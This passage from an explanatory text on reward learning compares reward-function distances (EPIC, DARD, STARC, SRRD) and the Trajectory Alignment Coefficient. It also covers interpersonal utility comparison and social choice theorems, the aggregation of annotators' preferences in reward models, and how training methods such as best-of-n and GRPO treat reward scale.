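The last column covers training that stops before it finds the best action. Suppose the agent starts by always taking the third action, which is truly worth 2. Under (0, 2, 1), that action and a coin toss between the first two are both worth 1, so training could move the agent to the coin toss, which is truly worth only 0.5. Under (1, 0, 2), the third action is still the best, but the first two are in the wrong order. Training could then move the agent from a coin toss between the second and third actions, truly worth 1.5, to the first action, truly worth 0, because both are worth 1 under this reward.

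Three published distances extend the recipe to problems with many steps.

| Distance | Changes to the reward that it ignores | Transition probabilities needed? | Proven limits on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping; positive scaling | No | Upper limit, relative to the size of the rewards |
| DARD | Shaping; positive scaling | Yes | None |
| STARC | Shaping; positive scaling; successor redistribution | Yes, or the ability to sample transitions | Upper and lower limits, relative to the range of achievable returns |

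### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions we choose. If we shape R with a potential Φ, the first term changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second term contains −γΦ(s′) and the third contains +Φ(s), which cancel this change. The remainder depends only on the average potential, and the last term removes it.

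The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. Correlating the total returns of whole episodes instead can make equivalent rewards look different, because shaping changes each return by −Φ(s₀), which varies with the start state. In a simple task with random starts, Gleave and colleagues found that two equivalent rewards were 0.56 apart when compared by episode returns, but less than 0.001 apart in EPIC distance.

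EPIC does not use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can detect differences that do not yet affect behaviour. In one small grid, two reward functions have the same optimal policy as long as the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from a cliff where the penalty for falling is 4.

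Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for reward B instead of reward A loses at most

16K · ‖A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

of the return under A, where D is the EPIC distance and ‖A‖ is the size of A's rewards. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two optimal agents do. It must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability that either agent makes that transition at any given step. The same formula applies in environments nobody has tested, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there.

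The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. With 10 states, 4 actions and equal coverage of all 400 transitions, K can be as high as 400. At that K, if γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, the limit is 64,000 times the distance. No agent could lose more than 20 here, so the limit is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0003.

### DARD

EPIC's canonical form averages over every pair of states, including pairs that no single step could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a problem for learned rewards. A reward model for a home robot was never trained on examples of the robot teleporting across a room, so its score for that event is likely to be arbitrary.

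Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws the states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a possible next state after s and S″ is a possible next state after s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the last step is again a correlation.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm, using transitions from random actions. They fitted one reward model to reward labels and another to comparisons. An agent trained on the first model earned a true return of 82.3, and one trained on the second earned 32.8. Under EPIC, the worse model was slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. Under DARD, the better model was closer, at 0.050 against 0.064. In a second environment, they built a reward that was correct for possible transitions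 and random noise for impossible ones. Agents learned well from it, and its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC.

DARD works poorly when all the transitions from a state have almost the same reward, such as when a robot moves in very small steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. Its last term can still include impossible transitions, because it pairs S′ with S″, which follows s′ rather than S′. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret.

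### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore everything that leaves the ordering of policies unchanged, including successor redistribution. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. Their main example of a canonical form starts from any fixed policy π:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from s under π, and the average is over the next states S′ that actually follow s and a. Averaging removes redistribution, and using V as a potential removes shaping. The result is the amount gained by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

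We can try this on the assistant that can decline a question, answer at once, or look the matter up, using a discount of 0.5 and a π that chooses among the three options uniformly at random. Their returns are 0, 1 and 1.5, which average 0.83, so their canonical rewards are −0.83, 0.17 and 0.67. The informed answer gets 0, because the assistant has no alternative at that point. The shaped rewards from the earlier example give the same four numbers, and the doubled rewards give twice as much, so both are at distance 0 from the original. The optimality-preserving version has returns of 9, −5 and 10, so its canonical rewards for the three options are 4.33, −9.67 and 5.33. When we divide by size and halve the difference as before, its distance from the original is 0.75, even though looking the matter up is best under both.

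Any policy will do here, whereas the canonical form from reward balancing requires the optimal value function.

Skalse and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret for every distance d in the family. If reward 2 ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then under reward 1 the loss from switching to π₂ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the expected return under reward 1 and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the distance chosen. There is also a lower limit: for some pair of policies that meets the same condition, the loss is at least another constant, L, times the same range and distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

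A policy's expected return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy collects it. If we treat policies as points in space, with these discounted counts as coordinates, a reward function gives a direction in which return increases. The worst-case regret depends on the angle between two of these directions, and every STARC distance stays within constant factors of that angle.

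Those factors matter when we interpret a distance. In the one-step problem, (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) were both 0.5 from (0, 1, 2). Suppose instead that π always takes the first action, so we subtract the first reward rather than the average. The distances are then 0.32 and 0.58. The statement "these rewards are 0.5 apart" is therefore not meaningful in the technical sense. Neither is "this reward is closer than that one", unless the gap is so large that no choice within the family would reverse it. Skalse and Abate describe STARC distances as unique up to such factors, which leaves a good deal of freedom in practice.

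### The dispute over EPIC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's limit on regret is relative to the size of the rewards, not to the range of returns that policies can achieve. In the earlier example, the reward is 51 for a successful search and −149 for a failed one, which averages 1 when 75% of searches succeed. A policy therefore gains only 1 by searching instead of waiting. EPIC's limit grows with the much larger individual rewards, so the agent could lose everything it might have gained without exceeding it. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives no upper limit on regret relative to the range of returns in any environment, and no lower limit either.

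EPIC also gives a positive distance between this reward and one that gives 1 per search, whereas a STARC distance for the environment with a 75% success rate is 0. Which answer is better depends on whether that rate might change, since the two rewards already rank searching differently at 74%.

Skalse and colleagues reply that when we want to evaluate a reward in a new environment, we can use that environment's transition probabilities or draw samples from it. That works if we know where the agent will operate. When we don't, EPIC has a real advantage because it doesn't need the dynamics.

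The experiments compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and known dynamics, and tested how well 223 measures tracked the regret of optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that measured length in the same way. Measuring length by absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. Other choices had larger effects. With one way of measuring size and distance, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form dropped to 0.052.

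In a larger environment, a simulated robot arm, the distances had to be estimated from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. These estimates are in the expected order, but noise inflated the smallest by nearly half the scale, so we should use such estimates only to rank candidates.

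### What a small distance guarantees

When the distance between two rewards is small, optimizing the wrong one loses little, even if they disagree about which action is best. In the one-step problem, (0, 10, 11) and (0, 11, 10) are 0.08 apart but have different best actions. Taking the wrong reward's best action loses 1 out of a possible 11, and the worst policy change that does not lower the wrong reward loses 1.9. A trained agent may still behave well when the distance is large, since the two rewards may differ only in how they rank policies that the agent never adopts.

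These guarantees also depend on which transitions we use to compare the rewards. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. They calculated EPIC distances from the true reward using transitions from an agent acting at random, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

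| Reward function | Random actions | Expert | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from behaviour, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. For the first three rewards, the choice of transitions changes the distance by less than a factor of two and does not affect the ranking. But Mirage looks better than all three if we use only random or expert behaviour, because neither agent often visits the false goal. The mixture reveals the problem because it follows the expert around the wall and then wanders. An agent in training searches for high rewards, so it is likely to find the places our sample missed.

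We could include every transition we can think of, but then much of the comparison would involve impossible events, and EPIC's bound on regret would be looser. STARC distances have a similar problem. The environment determines which rewards are at distance 0, but every other distance also depends on the canonical form and the weight given to each transition.

### Comparing rewards from incomplete data

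Sometimes we have only a log of transitions and their rewards, and can't find out the rewards for other transitions. A grid with 100 squares has 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how badly missing transitions affect EPIC's averages. They took a reward of 1 for every transition among eight states, shaped it with random potentials 1,000 times, and computed the canonical reward of one transition each time. Shaping shouldn't change this value, and with complete data it didn't. With about a third of the transitions missing, the value's standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36.

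The paper's own distance, SRRD, calculates each average from states that the log contains, and adds four more terms to cancel the shaping this would otherwise leave behind. The paper proves that the error from shaping is at most M/3Z for SRRD, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward. I would not give this comparison much weight, because the theorem assumes that almost no transitions allowed by the environment's dynamics are missing. It also divides each error by the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has twice as many terms as the others.

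The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred or specified reward functions for several agents, then tried to identify which agent a new reward function came from by finding the nearest known ones. They tested four kinds of reward in seven settings, including video games and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. The gains were often modest. For hand-written rewards in a grid, SRRD's accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 69.3% for EPIC and 70.0% for DARD. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not test a STARC distance, because estimating the value function V can take about as much computation as training an agent, and these methods are supposed to avoid that training.

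### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

All these distances require a second reward function to compare against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)* recommends them when the true rewards are available, as in a benchmark. Outside benchmarks, we may have only a person's opinion of which behaviour is better.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person compares pairs of trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and we check whether the reward function ranks each pair the same way. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, the coefficient is

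(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward and Y those tied only for the person. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a self-driving car with returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. These four options form six pairs. A person would probably prefer staying parked to the risky trip but agree with the reward function about the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

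Positive scaling does not change the coefficient, and neither does shaping if episodes never end and the two options in each pair have the same starting-state distribution. But the coefficient uses only the order of the expected returns, so it has no regret bound like those for EPIC and STARC.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water. They picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. Across these three conditions, their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 to 1.83 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient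 came from the same score that determined which agent was better. A real expert's ranking would probably be a less reliable guide.

In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, using one human expert's choices between 148 pairs of video clips. Agents trained on rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Both groups still adjusted the weights more than 40 times on average.

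Other researchers have started to use the coefficient without a person setting the weights. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game, and used the coefficient to discard the least promising ones before the compute-intensive training. They ranked stretches of driving by average reward per step instead of total reward, because the stretches varied in length. With this ranking, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the coefficient, although it can change what an agent does if episodes can end. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with known ones over the trajectories from training.

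Like the distances, the coefficient depends on the cases we choose to compare. In the driving example, any crash return below −90, whether −91 or −1,000,000, makes the risky trip worse than staying parked and gives a perfect coefficient of 1. But if the chance of a crash is 1%, a car with a crash return of −91 drives, because the trip's expected return is 8.99, while a car with a crash return of −1,000,000 stays parked.

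## When is it meaningful to add up the utilities of different people?

Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, must choose between options A and B. A is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and B is worth 0 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben, so A has the larger total. Doubling Ben's numbers changes none of his choices, including his choices among gambles, but B now has the larger total, 1.2 against 1. So if Ann's and Ben's utilities are measured on separate interval scales, the statement "A has the larger total utility" is not meaningful.

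Which total is larger can depend on the units chosen for Ann's and Ben's scales. It doesn't depend on where either scale puts its zero, since adding 5 to all of Ben's numbers would raise both totals by 5. To compare the totals, we need a reason to treat a unit on Ann's scale as equal to a unit on Ben's. Developers face the same problem when they train one reward model on many people's choices.

### What each kind of comparison allows

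Between 1970 and 1980, Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and Kevin Roberts worked out how the rules for ranking options depend on what we can compare between people. They treated each *comparability* assumption as a set of transformations that we may apply to everyone's utilities together. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses this classification to define what it means for an AI system that makes government decisions to be aligned with a society. In the table, which adapts the paper's version, person i has utility uᵢ and every multiplier is positive.

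| What we can compare | Admissible changes | A meaningful statement | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | φᵢ(uᵢ), with a separate increasing function for each person | "Ann prefers A to B" | Dictatorship |
| Each person's differences | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | "Ann's first gain is twice her second" | Dictatorship |
| Levels between people | φ(uᵢ), with the same increasing function for everyone | "Ann is better off than Ben" | Rank by the worst-off person, or by the best-off |
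| Differences between people | auᵢ + bᵢ | "Ann gains more than Ben loses" | Sum |
| Levels and differences between people | auᵢ + b | Both of the last two | Sum, worst-off, best-off |
| Ratios between people | auᵢ | "Ann is twice as well off as Ben" | All of these, and sums of powers or logarithms |

The last column assumes at least three options and a rule that meets four conditions. The rule must work for any utilities people might have. It must rank one option above another if everyone is better off with the first. Its ranking of two options must depend only on people's utilities for those two. It must also give the same ranking after any admissible change.

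Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if we know only each person's ranking, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. Sen showed that this remains true even if we give each person an interval scale. If Ann's utilities for A and B are 1 and 0, a transformation of the form au + b can turn them into 100 and 99.9, or into any other two numbers in the same order. A rule that compares two options at a time can therefore use only who prefers which, so Arrow's theorem still applies. An interval scale also gives ratios of differences, but these require at least three options.

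With a common unit, the sum is the only remaining rule that treats people alike and counts it as an improvement when someone gains and nobody loses. For two people, the proof uses the fact that these requirements make the rule depend only on the utilities, whichever options they belong to. Suppose the rule ranked (1, −1), an option that gives Ann 1 and Ben −1, above (0, 0). Since it treats people alike, it would also rank (−1, 1) above (0, 0). Each person's zero is free, so we can add 1 to all of Ann's utilities and subtract 1 from all of Ben's. This turns (−1, 1) into (0, 0) and (0, 0) into (1, −1), so the rule would rank (0, 0) above (1, −1), a contradiction. By the same argument, it can't rank (1, −1) below (0, 0), so the two must tie.

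Any two options with the same total differ by some (d, −d), so they tie for the same reason. If one option has a larger total, subtracting the excess from Ann's utility in that option produces a tie, so the original option was better.

The rule that ranks options by the worst-off person fails here, because adding 5 to all of Ann's utilities can change who is worst off. If levels are comparable but there is no common unit, the sum fails instead, because applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities can reverse which of two totals is larger, as squaring did earlier for the rewards of two routes. That function never changes which option's worst-off person has the higher utility.

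### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi found another route to adding utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences of a planner who ranks gambles on everyone's behalf. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everybody else is. Then the planner maximises the expected value of

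W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + c,

where the weights w and the constant c are fixed numbers.

Two gambles with the same expected utility for everyone must be equally good to the planner, so W depends only on people's expected utilities. If we mix two gambles with a coin toss, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles, and so is the planner's. Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages. Weighted sums plus a constant are the only functions that preserve all these averages.

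The theorem does not determine the weights. With the original numbers, a planner who weights Ann and Ben equally chooses A, and one who gives Ben more than 5/3 of Ann's weight chooses B. Both planners satisfy all the axioms. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because doubling Ben's utilities and halving his weight describes the same planner. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on the theorem to justify training AI systems on a weighted sum of people's utilities, and it also leaves the weights for someone else to choose.

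Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem would not establish utilitarianism even if we knew the weights. Utilitarians want to add up how well off people are, but the theorem adds up numbers that represent choices among gambles. Suppose each person's welfare is the square of her expected-utility number, as the cautious traveller's strength of preference was. One option gives two people utilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.9 and 0. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the first option (1 versus 0.9), but total welfare is higher for the second (0.81 versus 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5). Harsanyi's planner adds up the square roots of welfare, which gives more weight to welfare gains for people who are badly off.

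A defender could define welfare as whatever the expected-utility numbers measure. The theorem's sum is then a sum of welfare, but only by definition, and a critic who already has another measure of welfare has no reason to accept that definition. Broome's appeal to strength of preference is more promising because it brings in a further fact about people. We would still need a common unit for different people's strengths of preference.

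### Setting the unit, or doing without one

We could give everyone the same unit by convention. *Range normalisation* sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1 before adding. Economists call the resulting theory relative utilitarianism. *Variance normalisation* instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so the unit depends on all the options, not just the best and worst. When A and B are the only options, both methods make them tie.

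The *Nash product* avoids the need for a common unit by multiplying people's gains over some reference outcome:

(u₁ − r₁) × (u₂ − r₂) × …,

where rᵢ is person i's utility in the reference outcome. If we double Ben's utilities, every option's product doubles, so the ranking stays the same. If we add a constant to his utilities, it cancels.

We now add a compromise, C, worth 0.2 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben. The Nash product in the table uses each person's worst option as the reference point.

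| Method | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the original numbers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Sum after range normalisation | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | A and B tie |
| Sum after variance normalisation | 2.31 | 2.45 | 1.69 | B |
| Nash product | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | C |

Under variance normalisation, C breaks the tie between A and B even though C comes last. C is halfway up Ben's range but close to the bottom of Ann's, so Ben's utilities have a smaller standard deviation relative to their range, and dividing by the standard deviation gives him more influence. Range normalisation also depends on the list of options. Suppose we add an option worth 0.5 to Ann and −0.6 to Ben. Ben's range doubles, so the gap between A and B is now only half of his range, and A beats B by 1.5 to 1. Both methods escape Arrow's theorem by letting other options affect how we rank a pair.

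They also treat everyone as having the same amount at stake. This may be what we want in a vote, where each person should have an equal say, but it seems wrong if Ann's health depends on the decision and Ben only prefers one colour to another.

In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) recommend the Nash product for sharing public resources such as priority lanes on a highway. If a system gave priority to whoever reported the most urgent need, drivers would exaggerate. The Nash product removes one reason to exaggerate because it ignores the scale of each driver's utilities. They point out that it can meet Arrow's other conditions without comparing people's utilities, but only because we supply a reference outcome.

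The choice of reference outcome can decide which option wins. If the alternative to an agreement is worth −1 to Ann and −0.1 to Ben, the products are 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.48 for C, so B wins. If those two values are swapped, the products are 1.1, 0.16 and 0.39, so A wins. In each case, the person with less to lose from disagreement gets the option they prefer. This is a familiar feature of bargaining, but a planner who cares about fairness would first have to defend the reference outcome.

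### A unit from changes that benefit everyone

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a test for whether people's utilities share a unit. The test uses a family of changes to the state of society, one for each amount t. Making the change for t and then the change for t′ must have the same effect as making the change for t + t′. The simplest example is adding t units of some good. The family is a unit for a utility function u if the change for t raises u by exactly t wherever that change is possible. People's utilities are comparable if a single family is a unit for all of them.

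We can find such a family for Ann and Ben by taking probability away from C in a lottery over A, B and C, and giving 30% of it to A and 70% to B. For each unit of probability we move, Ann gains 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.1 and Ben gains 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12. If we divide Ann's utilities by 0.1 and Ben's by 0.12, the same change raises both by the same amount, so the utilities share a unit.

| Share of the probability that goes to A | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
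|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.12 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Both rows have a legitimate common unit, but A has the largest total in one row and B in the other. Any share between 20% and 50% benefits both people, and by varying it we can produce any ratio between their weights. A share of 35% reproduces range normalisation. Choosing a unit therefore amounts to choosing the weights that Harsanyi left open.

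Caradonna and Raines prove that the only transformations that always preserve comparability are those that replace each uᵢ with auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a for everyone. They derive this class from the definition of a unit, whereas earlier theorists had assumed it. They also show that, under much the same conditions as in earlier work, a planner who ranks comparable utilities must add them up.

A common unit requires some change that everyone likes, and sometimes there is none. If A and B are the only options and Ann and Ben prefer different ones, any shift of probability that helps Ann hurts Ben. Measuring utility in money does not guarantee a common unit. In one example, Caradonna and Raines measure three households' utilities by the income each would need at fixed prices, and show that these amounts have no common unit but their logarithms do. Adding the amounts favours one of two tax reforms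 that raise the same revenue, while adding the logarithms favours the other.

For gambles on money prizes, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, the theory connects several of the methods above. Using a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best as the common unit leads to range normalisation, and using other shifts that everyone likes leads to Harsanyi's sums with other weights. A second kind of change multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor and adjusts the probability of the worst to compensate. This multiplies everyone's expected gain over the worst prize by that factor, so it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each gain. Adding those logarithms ranks gambles as the Nash product does. If people's preferences are varied enough, any other common unit combines these two kinds of change.

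This gives a new reply to Sen and Weymark, who saw no reason to prefer expected utilities to other numbers that rank gambles the same way. In a varied society, suitably scaled expected utilities have a common unit, but squared expected utilities don't. Expected utilities are therefore not an arbitrary choice, though a utilitarian needs more than that. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that comparable numbers measure how well off people feel, so a critic who thinks welfare is the square of expected utility can accept every theorem and still say the planner is adding up the wrong thing.

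### Training one reward model on many people's choices

Developers who pool many people's comparisons are combining those people's preferences by an implicit rule, even if nobody chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained system follows that rule rather than society's preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the *Borda count*. It reflects how often people prefer a response, but it can miss how much they care.

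Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant changes average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

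Except with some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The rankings disagree in the grant example because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. For example, suppose half the population is like Ann, half is like Ben, and everyone always picks the option they prefer. A then wins half of its comparisons with B whether B is worth 0.6 or 1.2 to people like Ben, but A has the higher average in the first case and B has the higher average in the second.

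Pooling comparisons can mix different objectives as well as different people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on both.

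Noisy choices reveal how strongly a person feels, but pooling different people's choices can hide this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's log-odds of choosing one option over another are β times the difference in utility. Suppose β = 10 and 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The special option then wins half its comparisons, because a few people almost always choose it and everyone else chooses it slightly less than half the time. Comparisons between any two other options are also even. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data shows which option is special, although its average utility is 0.048 and that of the others is 0.0095.

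The best option here is five times as good as the rest. This ratio is meaningful only because Gölz and colleagues assume a common zero as well as a common unit. They prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a worst-case ratio better than about β/2 when there are many options. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average in direct comparisons, and it has little to do with the Nash product. Standard training can do far worse, with a worst-case ratio that grows exponentially with β when the trained model must stay close to a reference model.

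Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) describe a simpler failure in *The Sign Estimator*. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response by 1 and the other 30% prefer a second response by 3. The second response is better by 0.2 on average. But people choose the first 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 5% = 53% of the time, so the pooled fit ranks the first higher. If the minority's preference grows from 3 to 100, the second response becomes better by 29.3 on average, but people still choose the first 51% of the time. The logistic curve is almost flat at large differences, so making a strong preference stronger hardly changes how often people choose each response.

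Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between responses are normally distributed, the standard fit gives an average of people's utilities, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. People who choose more consistently therefore get less weight. For example, someone who chooses one response 73% of the time has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for someone who does so 95% of the time.

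Their alternative, the Sign Estimator, fits scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, rather than scores that match how often people make each choice. If people's departures from the average are symmetric, the majority in each comparison prefers the response with the higher average utility, so scores that follow the majority rank responses correctly. Without symmetry, the majority can choose the wrong response, as in the example with 70% and 30%, and the Sign Estimator would choose it too.

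Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, created by giving a language model survey answers from real Americans. The simulated people judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. Each utility function was a list of weights on features of the answers, which we can treat as a direction in space. Standard training produced a direction 63° away from the true average, compared with 41° for the Sign Estimator. Standard training also ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the average, compared with about 8% for the Sign Estimator. This is encouraging because the simulated preferences were not symmetric, although real annotators may disagree in other ways.

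We could also stop averaging and try to represent each group in proportion to its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, standard training without a penalty always produces the first. A system that produced each response in proportion to the share of people who rank it first would avoid this without comparing utilities between people. But pooled comparisons do not determine those shares. If half of people rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA, every comparison is even and nobody ranks B first. If the halves rank them BAC and CAB instead, every comparison is still even, but half of people rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are possible given the data and choose a policy that gives each group some representation.

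More comparisons from each person would help if developers recorded who made them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, enough choices by one person determine her utilities up to a constant, and we could then average across people. The unit of utility would still depend on assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, as both Gölz and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues do. If Ben pays more attention than Ann, so that his log-odds are twice as large for the same strength of feeling, his fitted utilities double and B overtakes A. Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify averaging, but the theorem does not imply that people's utilities should have equal weights.

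## How do training methods treat the scale of a reward?

Developers can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several responses or to train a language model. Each method depends on only some features of the scores, so certain changes to the scores don't affect its result. These often differ from the changes that leave the scores' fit to the preference data the same. If a method depends on a feature the data didn't determine, an arbitrary choice of numbers will affect the result.

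### One reward and three methods

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four responses, A, B, C and D, and the language model currently produces each 25% of the time.

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With two draws, we keep D if it appears at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.75² = 44%. The probabilities for C, B and A are 31%, 19% and 6%. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leads to the same choice, even if the function differs between prompts.

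The second method is training with a penalty for departing from a reference model, whose best policy we gave earlier without a proof. For a given prompt, the policy π maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − λ Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Let π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

λ ln Z − λ Σ π(y)·ln[π(y)/π\*(y)].

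The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. As before, adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change π\*. Multiplying the scores by c has the same effect as dividing λ by c, so the scale of the reward matters only relative to the penalty.

The third method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage of

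(r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Here the advantage is relative to the group's average, not to the best action. If we replace r with ar + b, where a is positive, b cancels in the numerator and a cancels in the ratio. This holds even if a and b differ between prompts.

The table applies all three methods to the same four scores. The GRPO group contains each response once.

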